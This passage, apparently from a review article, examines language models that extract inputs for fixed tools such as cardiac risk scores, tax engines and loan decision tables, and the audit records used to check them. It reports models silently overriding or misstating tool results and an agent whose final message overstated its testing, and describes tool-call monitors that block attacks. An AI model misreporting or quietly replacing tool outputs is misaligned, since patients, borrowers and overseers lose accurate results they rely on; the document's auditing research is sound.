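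They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, using a method from researchers at Wells Fargo. The method compares the applicant with an approved one, divides the difference in their scores among the input features much as SHAP does, and reports the features with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be one who barely qualified. A comparison with a much stronger applicant, as in Wells Fargo's illustration, shows less clearly where the refused applicant fell short.

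Dividing up the score can also hide the most useful correction. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

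Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work here but not in the housing case, where correcting either fact alone doesn't change the result. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, a lender can rerun the tool on corrected versions of the application and report the smallest set of corrections that leads to approval. For the housing family, that set contains both the assets and the home. The lender can run this search even if the tool is a black box, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional factor, and the lender has to exclude changes that the applicant can't make.

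## Tests on real records and reports from deployed systems

Many of the tests described so far used cases that researchers had written or tidied up. Real records are messier: a hospital letter can run to several pages, repeat old measurements and leave out a diagnosis that is obvious from the blood tests. Studies on such records can show whether extraction still works. Company reports can show how deployed systems divide the work between tool and model, although these companies publish very little about errors.

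### Records from a German heart centre

Roeschl and colleagues tested their pipelines on the records of 255 patients. Of these, 179 had catheter ablation to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, between January 2020 and July 2023. For each of these patients, the models read one discharge letter. The other 76 had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and a team of doctors had assessed them in 2022. For each of them, the models read two discharge letters and three reports on scans and other examinations.

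The pipelines computed CHA2DS2-VASc and HAS-BLED, a points score for bleeding risk, for the patients with atrial fibrillation. For those with aortic stenosis, they computed EuroSCORE II, which estimates the percentage risk of dying after heart surgery.

Two cardiologists independently read every file to establish the right answers, without seeing the treating physicians' documented scores. A third settled their disagreements, and the researchers calculated the reference scores from the agreed values. They also removed the physicians' scores from the documents so the models couldn't copy them.

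Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested in three setups. In the model-only setup, the model did the whole calculation from a single prompt. In the other two, the model extracted each input and fixed code computed the score. The retrieval setup gave the model passages from guidelines and papers to help it extract the inputs, while the pipeline gave it instructions written by experts.

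| Who produced the score | Agreement on risk category (α) | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieval, then code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model with expert instructions, then code | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The categories were those that matter for treatment, such as a CHA2DS2-VASc score below 2 or of at least 2. RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives extra weight to large errors. The RMSE averages here mix points with percentages, so they are useful for ranking the methods, but their sizes have no clear meaning.

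The version with retrieval also used fixed code, but its agreement was only half the pipeline's. So most of the pipeline's advantage in agreement came from the experts' instructions. For example, the experts instructed the model to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, even if the letter didn't mention the disease.

How much the code helped depended on the score. When models worked alone on CHA2DS2-VASc, their totals matched the points they had listed more than 97% of the time, so there was little arithmetic for code to correct. EuroSCORE II is a logistic regression, so its arithmetic is much harder. Five of the six models reported percentages that matched their listed inputs in at most 15.8% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but a fair number of its percentages still didn't match its inputs. An auditor who recalculated a mismatched score from the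 listed inputs would get a different answer from the one the doctor saw.

The researchers also measured how often the models got individual inputs right, averaged over all six:

| Score | Model alone | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| HAS-BLED | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| EuroSCORE II | 91.9% | 95.0% |

If errors are independent across the seven CHA2DS2-VASc inputs, 97.4% accuracy per input means that about 83% of patients (0.974⁷) have all seven correct. At 91.7%, the share is about 55%. By this estimate, the pipeline cut the share of patients with a wrong input by more than half, but roughly one in six could still have one.

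One common extraction error was using the everyday meaning of a medical term. HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic reading is above 160, but models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The same patient can be a "yes" for high blood pressure in CHA2DS2-VASc and a "no" in HAS-BLED, so a record of "high blood pressure: yes" needs to include the name of the score.

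The pipeline did worst on inputs that require interpretation, such as the NYHA class, which grades how much heart failure limits a patient's daily activity. The cardiologists also disagreed most about these inputs, so some of the remaining errors may be cases where the letter supports more than one answer.

### Physicians' scores and patients' care

The researchers compared the pipeline with scores that physicians had documented during ordinary work, so the low agreement for physicians doesn't show that they are bad at calculating scores. Some may have copied an old score or not had time to check the definitions. Physicians had documented HAS-BLED for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, or about 36 people. Their agreement with the cardiologists on this score was −0.06, slightly worse than chance, but α is unstable when a sample is small or nearly everyone falls into one category.

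Physicians might also have known things that weren't in the letters. Roeschl and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation, because unrecorded risk factors would have raised the physicians' scores, which were lower on average. That is reasonable, but a physician who knew that a recorded diagnosis was wrong would also have given a lower score.

The researchers worked out what the pipeline, running on DeepSeek-R1, would have changed for 142 patients with a documented CHA2DS2-VASc score. It correctly identified 11 patients whose score called for an anticoagulant when their physicians' assessment had not. It also found two who might not need one. Both the pipeline and the physicians missed two other patients who should have been recommended treatment.

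The study was *retrospective*, meaning it used old records. No doctor saw the pipeline's scores and no patient's treatment changed, so the study doesn't show that the pipeline improves care. Some of the 11 patients might have refused the drug or had a high risk of bleeding. To find out whether the scores prevent strokes, a hospital would have to show them to some doctors and not others, then compare prescriptions, strokes and serious bleeds between the two groups.

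The test conditions were also easier than those in a hospital. The researchers checked the scanned text by hand and corrected errors that affected the scores. They required a full set of reports for each patient with aortic stenosis and included only 76 of the 90 they considered. All the reports came from one centre, so the instructions may suit the way its doctors write. Because the code's answer was final, the study couldn't measure whether a model would override the score or describe it faithfully.

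Other tests on real records had less encouraging results. In Jin and colleagues' test on emergency notes from Yale, the system had to choose among calculators and often made assumptions about missing values. The German researchers chose the score in advance and told the model how to handle each input, which, along with their use of newer models, probably explains part of the difference. Similarly, in an earlier study by the German group, models did poorly at choosing treatments according to guidelines when they read original clinical reports, and did much better after people had organized the information for them.

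### Silent faults between the agent and the tool

Correct inputs and a correct tool aren't enough if the connection between them loses information. A model usually reaches an outside database through a *wrapper*, a small program that translates the model's tool calls for the database's *API*, the interface that lets programs query it. In September 2026, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan audited such connections in ToolUniverse, a platform that links models to scientific databases (*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, 2026).

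A failure counted as silent if the call appeared to succeed, the result was incomplete or unclear for the task, and nothing warned the user or the model. For example, an API might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then describe those 1,000 as "the records".

The audit began with 63 databases and other resources. An AI agent compared their websites, manuals, APIs and wrappers to find likely faults, and wrote queries to test for each one. A second agent, based on a small Gemini model, ran the queries in ToolUniverse. The researchers tried four more queries if the fault appeared and two more if it didn't. Two of the researchers then checked the results for 15 resources by hand and repeated the tests.

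They confirmed 91 silent faults in 198 test cases, or 46%:

| Where the fault arose | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, gives the probability that a peptide is active, but the API leaves it out. |
| Wrapper | 25 | ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops the mark. |
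| Underlying resource or the agent's interpretation | 11 | The agent read a statistical score from ChIP-Atlas, a database on gene regulation, as a general confidence score. |
| Unclear | 3 | |

The most common kind of fault was missing data (38 instances), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20). The researchers classed only five as misinterpretation by the agent. In the ChIP-Atlas case, the score is −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* measures how likely a finding is to be a false alarm. A score of 50 therefore means *q* is 0.00001, not that the database is 50% confident.

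The audit tested places where a fault already seemed likely, so 46% is the share of suspected faults that turned out to be real, not the share of tool calls that fail silently. Singh and colleagues say that their proportions are not representative. They also write in one place that they chose the 15 resources at random, and in another that they chose resources with documented candidate faults.

The types of fault are still a useful guide for a hospital. Suppose the web page for a risk calculator warns that the score doesn't apply to patients who have already had a stroke, but the API returns only the number. The model never receives the warning, even though tests of the calculation will all pass. The agent in the audit generally reported visible failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete. A hospital therefore has to compare what the model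 receives with what a person would see in the original tool, and repeat the comparison when the tool or its wrapper changes.

### TurboTax

In TurboTax, Intuit's tax software, the user enters their details, a tax engine computes the return, and a language model explains the result. *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers* (Singh, 2025), a conference talk by an Intuit engineer, describes the system. TurboTax processed 44 million returns for the 2023 tax year, although some of these users may not have received an explanation from the language model.

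Intuit handles tasks known in advance separately from open questions. For a refund summary, which is a known task, tax specialists write the prompt and the software fills in the person's figures. Intuit used Anthropic's Claude for these summaries. Until a few months before the talk, it sent open questions, such as whether someone can deduct the cost of a dog, to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

AARP's *Tax Preparers Are Using AI to Help You File Your Returns*, an article from the American organization for older people, gives an example of an explanation in which the user qualifies for homeowner tax breaks and can deduct $6,771 in mortgage interest. The engine has already computed the return by then, so a faulty explanation can't change the tax unless the user acts on it, for instance by deleting a correct deduction. The main risk with these explanations is that they don't accurately reflect the tool's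 output.

Someone at the talk asked how the company would notice if the engine returned $11,235 and the model wrote $11,100. Singh replied that machine-learning models check the text for invented numbers before the user sees it. He didn't explain how they make the comparison or how many errors they miss.

Checking only the numbers also leaves much of an explanation unchecked. Intuit says in a statement that Claude answers questions such as why someone's refund is lower than last year. A reply could contain only correct figures but attribute the drop to a higher salary when the cause was the loss of a tax credit. To catch this, Intuit would have to compute the effect of each change with the engine and check the reply's reasons as well as its numbers against the results.

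Intuit has other checks that may catch such errors. Tax specialists grade explanations for accuracy, relevance and coherence during development. Another language model then grades later versions, following instructions that Intuit refines using the specialists' grades. It also grades a sample of the explanations that real users receive. The specialists grade again after large changes, such as a new tax year. Even moving from one version of Claude to another took substantial testing, and letting a model write the explanations means repeating such work.

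The company says it tested thousands of examples, but it doesn't give the results. Most of the available figures concern other matters. Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers*, a marketing page, reports that users found the explanations with Claude more helpful than earlier ones and that more users completed their returns, but it gives no numbers for either claim. Users can't easily tell whether an explanation is right, so they might also give a high rating to one that is clear but wrong.

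Intuit has kept its engine as models have improved. One of its executives told Money (2026) that the company tested leading models before the 2026 tax season and found that they mixed up tax years and deadlines, misinterpreted new benefits and made calculation errors. The tests were private, and models have improved since then. Intuit also has an interest in the result because the engine is its main product.

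Intuit launched a TurboTax app inside ChatGPT early in 2026 and made the engine available inside Claude in April. According to the April announcement by TurboTax (2026), users can get tax estimates and refund projections in both, where the orchestrating model belongs to another company. The announcement doesn't describe any check on what Claude or ChatGPT writes after receiving an estimate, so it isn't evidence that the checks inside TurboTax also apply there. The figures it gives are about savings. In a pilot, a feature that looks for missed deductions and credits found some for 12% of users, who reported saving $327 on average.

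Outsiders have tested Intuit's assistant, but not its explanations of computed returns. In 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler put 16 difficult tax questions to the chatbots of TurboTax and its competitor H&R Block. Up to half of the first answers were inaccurate or irrelevant, according to *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the American tax authority that helps taxpayers.

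One question was where a daughter should file taxes if she attends college in another state. H&R Block's chatbot answered that she had to file in both states, but she needs to do so only if she earns money in the other one. The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist*, an article from a New York society of accountants, reports that Intuit then changed where its assistant looked first for answers. The assistant did much better when Fowler retested it, but a quarter of its replies still contained irrelevant information. H&R Block objected that his questions were not specific enough.

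These products have changed since, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They also provide little evidence about the tax engine, because the chatbots answered general questions from help pages and other text. But a user may not notice when a conversation moves from an explanation of a computed figure to general advice that no tool has checked. A label next to each answer could show which kind it is.

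### A tax engine that a model helped to write

The tax software company april also computes returns with fixed software, but it used AI to write that software. Its founder, Ben Borodach, told Money that an in-house tool turned tax law into code about 20 times as fast as people working alone. The software can now prepare state returns throughout the United States, and companies including PayPal offer it to customers.

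One mistranslated rule would affect every return it applies to until someone corrected the code, as with any rules a model writes in advance. The figure of 20 is the company's own and measures speed. Separate counts of the errors specialists found in the drafts and after release would be more useful.

### Lending and insurance

Banks also use AI to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Public accounts of these systems tend to give less detail than Intuit does.

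*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes one of the larger deployments, a system that helps more than 800 analysts assess corporate loans by finding relevant passages in financial reports and industry analyses. Senior credit analysts chose realistic questions and marked the relevant passages, and the researchers used these to evaluate the search. The paper reports that the system reduced document review from several hours to about three minutes. The time saved doesn't show whether the analysts made better loans, or whether they overlooked anything the search had missed. The documents are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation.

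Taktile sells software that banks and insurers use to automate decisions. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Taktile's chief executive, Maik Taro Wehmeyer, described the usual division of work between agents, fixed rules and people. For an insurance claim, an agent reads the documents and matches them to the customer's coverage, then the insurer's fixed rules decide. Routine claims go through automatically, and a person handles unusual ones. This is a vendor's view, and Wehmeyer named no customers and gave no results.

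He warns against one popular measure, the share of cases that a company handles without a person. That share can rise while the company approves bad loans or pays claims it should have refused. He suggests watching approval rates and how often people correct an agent's work, which he calls the "override rate". These are overrides by people, not by a model. A low rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it gives them.

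*Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a commercial insurance prototype that shows in more detail how fixed rules can depend on a model. Ten rules check each application for cover. Some are hard stops, which send the application to a person however confident the system is. Others are warnings, which lower the system's confidence score and go into the audit record. The system also logs the time, inputs, outputs, duration and success of every tool call.

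The hard stops use values the system extracts from the application, such as the number of a driver's traffic violations. They don't use the results of outside lookups, which are stand-ins for real services in the prototype. If the model extracts "0" when the document lists four violations, the rule won't stop the application, and only a person who opens the document will find the error. The system ran 20 scenarios without a technical failure, which shows the software works but not that its decisions are right.

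### Decision tables

Many companies already keep their rules in decision tables, and some now let agents use them. Decision Model and Notation, or DMN, is a standard way of writing such tables so that managers can read them and software can run them. A simplified table for a business loan might look like this:

| Rule | Is the business in a barred country? | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
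| 1 | Yes | Any | Refuse |
| 2 | No | Above 60 | Send to a person |
| 3 | No | 60 or below | Approve |

The agent finds the country in the company's documents, a separate tool supplies the risk score, and the table returns the decision. A business in a barred country gets a refusal even with an excellent risk score. To change the limit from 60 to 50, the bank edits two cells and saves a new version of the table. It doesn't have to rely on a model to apply a revised prompt consistently.

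*AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) proposes a fuller version with legal rules at the top, then the company's policies, then a model's score. If rules conflict, a refusal required by regulation takes priority over a block for high risk, which takes priority over an approval. For each decision, the system records which rule applied, the evidence that triggered it and the version number. It also stores the lists and thresholds in force at the time, so that someone can replay the decision after they change.

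In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, a talk at the software conference QCon AI Boston (Porcelli, 2026), an agent calls a DMN decision table as a tool. The same table can also act as a guardrail, a check on what a language model is about to do. Porcelli heads Aletyx, a company that builds such systems. According to the conference's description of the talk, ordinary code written by a model tends to mix rules with other instructions, which makes it hard to find the part that implements a particular regulation. In a decision table, each regulation can have its own visible place. The argument is sensible, but the only evidence for it in the description is a live demonstration, which doesn't show how often agents pass the wrong values to the table or misreport its answer.

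Software could also check the values. In a design from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), the model reads a document, answers one question about it in a fixed format, and supplies a quotation. Ordinary software checks that the quotation occurs in the document and stores the answer with a code that identifies the source. The system then uses fixed rules to accept or reject the answer and records the reason. If someone later withdraws the document, the system also withdraws every conclusion that depended on it.

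For the 76-year-old woman, the model would have to quote words from her notes to support "diabetes: yes", which would make the entry much easier for a doctor to check. The software would reject an invented quotation. It could still accept a real one that doesn't support the answer, such as a line about her mother's diabetes, so a person or a separate test has to check the meaning.

### Missing error rates

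None of these companies' accounts includes an override rate for a live system or a measure of how often the system is faithful to the tool output. Intuit describes committees, testing before release, monitoring and extra review for AI in lending, but a user can't tell from these procedures how often an explanation is wrong.

Even a good test result could leave many errors at this scale. If a company checks 3,000 randomly chosen explanations and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.1%. If ten million people each read one explanation, up to 10,000 of them could get a wrong one. That might be acceptable for a remark about mortgage interest, but less so for an explanation of why a bank refused a loan.

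Companies could publish such figures without revealing anyone's data. Intuit already has the engine's results and samples the explanations, so its specialists could report how many explanations they checked, how many contained a wrong number and how many gave a wrong reason. A lender could report how often its agent's recommendation differed from the scorecard and how often the agent mentioned the difference. It could also plant known mistakes in the cases its reviewers receive and count how many they catch.

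## What reviewers can establish from the record

Since companies don't publish error rates for these systems, an outsider has to judge each decision from its audit record. Engineers have designed several kinds of record for this purpose, but there is much less evidence on whether people who read them find more mistakes.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose the program returned 5 for the 76-year-old woman, but the model told her doctor that her risk was low, and the doctor prescribed nothing. A reviewer who investigates later needs seven items:

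| Item | In her case | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | "Type 2 diabetes", from a letter of 3 March | Whether the inputs are true |
| Extracted inputs | Age 76, female, diabetes yes, and so on | Whether the model read the notes correctly |
| Tool version | CHA2DS2-VASc, with a treatment threshold of 2 | Whether a replay gives the same result |
| Raw output | 5 | Whether the program worked |
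| Value used | 1 | Whether the model overrode the program |
| Text shown | "Her risk is low" | Whether the model reframed the result |
| Final decision | No anticoagulant | Whether the doctor followed the advice |

The reviewer can find the override only if the record holds both the raw output and the value used. If it holds only the 1, the reviewer can run the program again, get 5 and see that something went wrong, but can't tell what. The program may have returned 5 and the model replaced it, or the program may have had a bug that day and returned 1, which the model then used. The hospital would have to fix a different component in each case.

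The record also needs to include every tool call, even failed and repeated ones, because an override is silent only if the model neither mentions it nor supports it with a new call. The value the model used is the hardest item to store, since the model may write "low risk" without stating a number. Developers can make the model enter the number in a separate field, but it might enter 5 there and still write its advice as if the score were 1, so the reviewer has to compare the field with the text.

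### A billing check with coded reasons

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design that stores most of these items. The design checks whether a doctor's bill agrees with the fee catalogue and the treatment notes.

Fixed rules handle everything that depends only on structured data. They find the version of the catalogue valid on the treatment date, look up each code, add up the quantities, and check for codes that a doctor may not bill together. The language model then compares each item that has a rule with the notes and gives one of three answers: the notes support the item, they contradict it, or a required detail is missing. For the first two answers, it must quote the notes.

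Each check records a code, the items it concerns, and any quotations. Ordinary software then derives the outcome from the codes. If several of the outcomes below apply, the one nearest the top takes precedence.

| Outcome | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| Not supported | Too large a quantity, two incompatible codes, or notes that contradict an item |
| Not evaluable | No applicable rule, no usable assessment from the model, or no valid quotation |
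| Insufficient documentation | A required detail is missing from the notes |
| Supported | Every rule check passed and the notes support every item |

The design is *fail-closed*, meaning that it withholds approval when a piece is missing. If the model crashes or times out, the software enters a code for an incomplete basis, and the bill can't reach "supported". The same happens if the model judges an item supported or contradicted but none of the quotations it gives appears word for word in the notes. The record keeps the model's original answer next to the code that replaced it, so a reviewer can see what the software changed.

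The outcome of two test cases depends on the catalogue version. In both, the notes describe three separate blood samples and the doctor bills for three. The 2024 catalogue allows two and the 2025 catalogue allows three, so the software should reject the bill from November 2024 and accept the one from October 2025.

The researchers tested the design on 36 short German cases with an invented catalogue of 14 codes. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and the expected answers, and two of the researchers revised them. Four open models ran each case both under the contract and with a single prompt that contained the whole catalogue and asked for the outcome.

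| Model | Correct outcomes, contract | Correct outcomes, single prompt | Wrong approvals, contract | Wrong approvals, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

In total, the contract got 111 of 144 outcomes right and the single prompt got 118. But the contract wrongly approved 6 bills and the single prompt 16, mostly because of MedGemma. An insurer that fears paying false claims might accept that tradeoff. However, each model ran only once, and the catalogue was small enough to fit in a prompt, which may not be true of a real fee schedule.

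The requirement for quotations led the software to reject 21 answers that lacked a valid quotation, 19 of which were correct. These counts cover all the models and include a variant of the contract without lists of required details. In one case, the notes explicitly stated that the doctor had not carried out an examination on the bill. Gemma correctly answered that the notes contradicted the item but quoted nothing, so the outcome was "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". This kind of error is fairly harmless because the bill still isn't approved, but a person has to redo work that the model did correctly.

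As in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, the software can't tell whether a real quotation supports the answer. Hölter and colleagues point out that even a single matching letter or digit can pass the check.

The lists of required details helped more clearly. On 14 items with missing information, removing the lists reduced Gemma's correct answers from 13 to 7 and MedGemma's from 5 to 0. The two Qwen models gave three and one fewer correct answers. A hospital could apply this to a risk score by giving the model the definition of each input, as the German heart centre's pipeline did.

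One case, a bill with a code that wasn't in the catalogue, shows how the contract prevents a contradictory record. With the single prompt, Qwen3 14B's output included a finding that no rule applied to the item, yet it returned "supported" for the whole bill. Under the contract, software derives the outcome from the codes, so the same finding led to "not evaluable". The researchers didn't test whether such records help human reviewers, and they name this as the next step.

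### Five conditions for an audit

A bill has a fixed set of checks, but an agent that sends messages and calls many tools may need a broader record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions of auditability. The right-hand column applies them to the case of the 76-year-old woman.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | A gap that would prevent an answer |
|---|---|---|
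| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists the call to the program but not the inputs |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out a failed call and a retry |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log has no field for the reason for an override |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log doesn't show whether the model or the doctor changed the score |
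| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone with access could have edited it |

Most dimensions have one measure of whether evidence exists and another of its quality. For actions, coverage is the share of relevant actions in the record, and fidelity is the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action. If a log lists all 100 calls to a program but keeps only two of the four fields an auditor needs for each call, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%.

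Nian and colleagues measure the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record. An auditor who applies a policy to a record can find that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the answer is *undecidable*. Nian and colleagues give a simple proof that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, the answer is always undecidable. For example, a hospital that requires a reason for every override but stores no reasons can't check compliance for any patient, no matter how many other events it logs.

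The paper offers three sets of measurements:

- *Before use.* A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, of which it classed 269 as critical. In 64% of them, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about auditability.
- *During use.* A program that inspects every tool call before it runs added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also stored each call's inputs, output and time in a signed record.
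- *After logs have disappeared.* A method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text attributed 82% to 87% of the words and word pieces to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

The delay of 8.3 milliseconds is good evidence that slowdown is not a good reason to skip storing the raw output. A component that monitors tool calls may still miss the text the doctor reads, because the model can write that text without calling a tool. Identifying who wrote a sentence also doesn't recover a score that nobody stored. The researchers built all three tools, haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a single system, and report no test with human auditors.

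### Audit trails and evidence graphs

An auditor may also need to know why a particular version of the model was in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which model version and prompt were live when the assistant made the recommendation, and who had approved them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several logging systems.

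An architecture published in January 2026 has three layers. Small programs called emitters capture events such as training runs, tests and prompt changes. The system stores these events in one chronological log, and auditors use the log to reconstruct what happened. People also enter approvals and exceptions, with their reasons, so a reviewer can find when a change was made and who allowed it.

To reveal tampering, each entry contains a hash, a short code that software computes from its contents and from the previous entry's hash:

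hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that gives a completely different code, or hash, if even one character changes. If someone later changes the woman's score from 5 to 1, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, the next entry no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the hashes with an outside service. None of this prevents the system from storing a false statement.

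The researchers wrote a small Python library to show that the design is practical. To protect privacy, it records hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. Reviewers can use a hash to verify that a saved copy of the advice is unchanged, but they can't read the advice from it. A hospital would therefore have to keep the full text elsewhere, under stricter access rules. The researchers didn't test the audit trail with auditors, and they call for studies of how auditors use such data.

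The one event that matters can also be hard to find in a long log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, August 2026) introduces a system that arranges an agent's work as a graph, which a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. The lowest layer consists of the original messages, tool calls and results. The next layer groups them into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output or a saved table, and the top layer groups those into phases such as "inspect" or "validate". Labelled links show how the parts are related, for example that a step *uses* a file, *produces* a table or *supports* a claim.

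In one of the two demonstrations, an agent added a function to an existing program. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and ran a second test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph linked each test to the code it covered, so a reviewer could see that the first run hadn't tested the safeguard.

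Ordinary software builds the graph's lowest layer, but a language model decides how to group the records and which links to draw. The model can get both wrong, so Kim and colleagues describe the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. A reviewer who trusts a "supports" link without opening the evidence is relying on a second model to check the first. The paper has no experiment with reviewers.

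### When people read the same record

Someone still has to interpret the record, which is harder than it sounds. Adeniji and colleagues tested this on runs from their calculator experiment, in which models often replaced wrong results without saying so. A program had labelled each run by whether the model checked a result with the tool, counting any repeated calculation as a check. One of the researchers then reviewed 90 runs, 81 of which could be compared with the program's label. The counts below are derived from the paper's figures.

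| | Reviewer found a check | Reviewer found no check |
|---|---|---|
| Program found a check | 4 | 12 |
| Program found no check | 2 | 63 |

The program and the reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 runs, or 82.7%. Because checks were rare, a program that always answered "no check" would have agreed with the reviewer more often, on 75 runs, or 92.6%. The reviewer confirmed a check in only 4 of the 16 runs where the program reported one.

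Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

The scale is the same as for Krippendorff's α, with 0 for chance agreement. The program reported a check in 16 runs and the reviewer in 6. If they had given out those labels independently, the expected agreement would have been

*p*ₑ = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) ≈ 0.76

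so κ is about (0.83 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.29. The program and the reviewer achieved less than a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

The 12 runs in the top right corner all came from the program's rule about repeated calculations. In the two runs at the bottom left, the model explained why a result was wrong without recalculating it.

This reviewer could see the program's labels and had chosen which runs to read. The researchers therefore gave 40 randomly chosen runs to two other people, who couldn't see any labels. The two agreed on 30 of the runs, with a kappa of 0.29. Their kappas with the program were 0.28 and −0.18. So a better program wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because people don't agree on what counts as checking.

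The same two people agreed much more often on a more concrete question. In a separate set of calculator errors, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the model had carried forward. When they had to decide whether the model had replaced the value quietly, they agreed in only 24 of 42, with a kappa of 0.17. A hospital would therefore do well to ask reviewers for facts, such as what the tool returned and which number the model used, and let software determine from their answers whether the model overrode the tool. Its reviewers would still have a harder job than these two, who knew the correct value for each faulty result.

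*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that writes peer reviews of scientific papers and records its evidence in a log. In another audit, two people examined 120 points from its reviews and the 172 log entries behind them. They found more failures in how the system recorded the paper in the log than in how it used the log to write the review. For instance, it read numbers from the wrong row or column, or added explanations that the paper never gave. This suggests that reviewers of a clinical record should look first for errors in extraction.

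### Whether people catch the errors

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers can find errors by giving clinicians, loan officers or auditors a tool's result, a model's explanation and the full record, planting errors in some cases, and counting how many they find. No such study seems to exist. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a tool estimates the risk of death from heart failure and language models explain the estimate. Three clinicians rated the system's output for ten invented patients. They mostly found the explanations clear, but rated the advice on reducing uncertainty only 2.3 out of 5 for accuracy. The evaluation did not test whether they would notice a wrong explanation.

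*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the nearest experiment on lending. The researchers asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone, then saw a separate model's prediction and could change their mind. Some could explore the prediction through a dashboard with SHAP and other explanation methods, and others through a chat. People relied too much on the prediction with either interface, and a chat run by language model agents made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The experiment didn't test a full audit record, and a professional loan officer might be more sceptical than the participants were.

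Other experiments found little benefit from explanations in prose:

- Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had people predict incomes and reoffending with the help of a conventional prediction tool. Adding GPT-4's analysis of each factor didn't significantly improve their decisions. GPT-4 didn't know how the tool worked, and the researchers had instructed it to explain how the factors supported the prediction, so it had no reason to point out a mistake.
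- Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people GPT-4o's own predictions about incomes and school results. Explanations left accuracy about the same. They made people follow the predictions more often, both when these were right and when they were wrong.
- Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested the arrangement more closely, with a prediction tool, its SHAP values and a model's written account of them. But the readers were language models standing in for people. They judged the size of the tool's error correctly in 41.7% of cases without the written account and 39.2% with it. On unusual inputs, the accounts made them less likely to flag an unreliable prediction.

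However, the usefulness of a model's explanations depends on their subject. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. They got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its predictions alone, while the AI by itself got 60%. The explanations probably helped because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, whereas a loan application can't prove that the applicant will repay. Even with explanations, people corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers.

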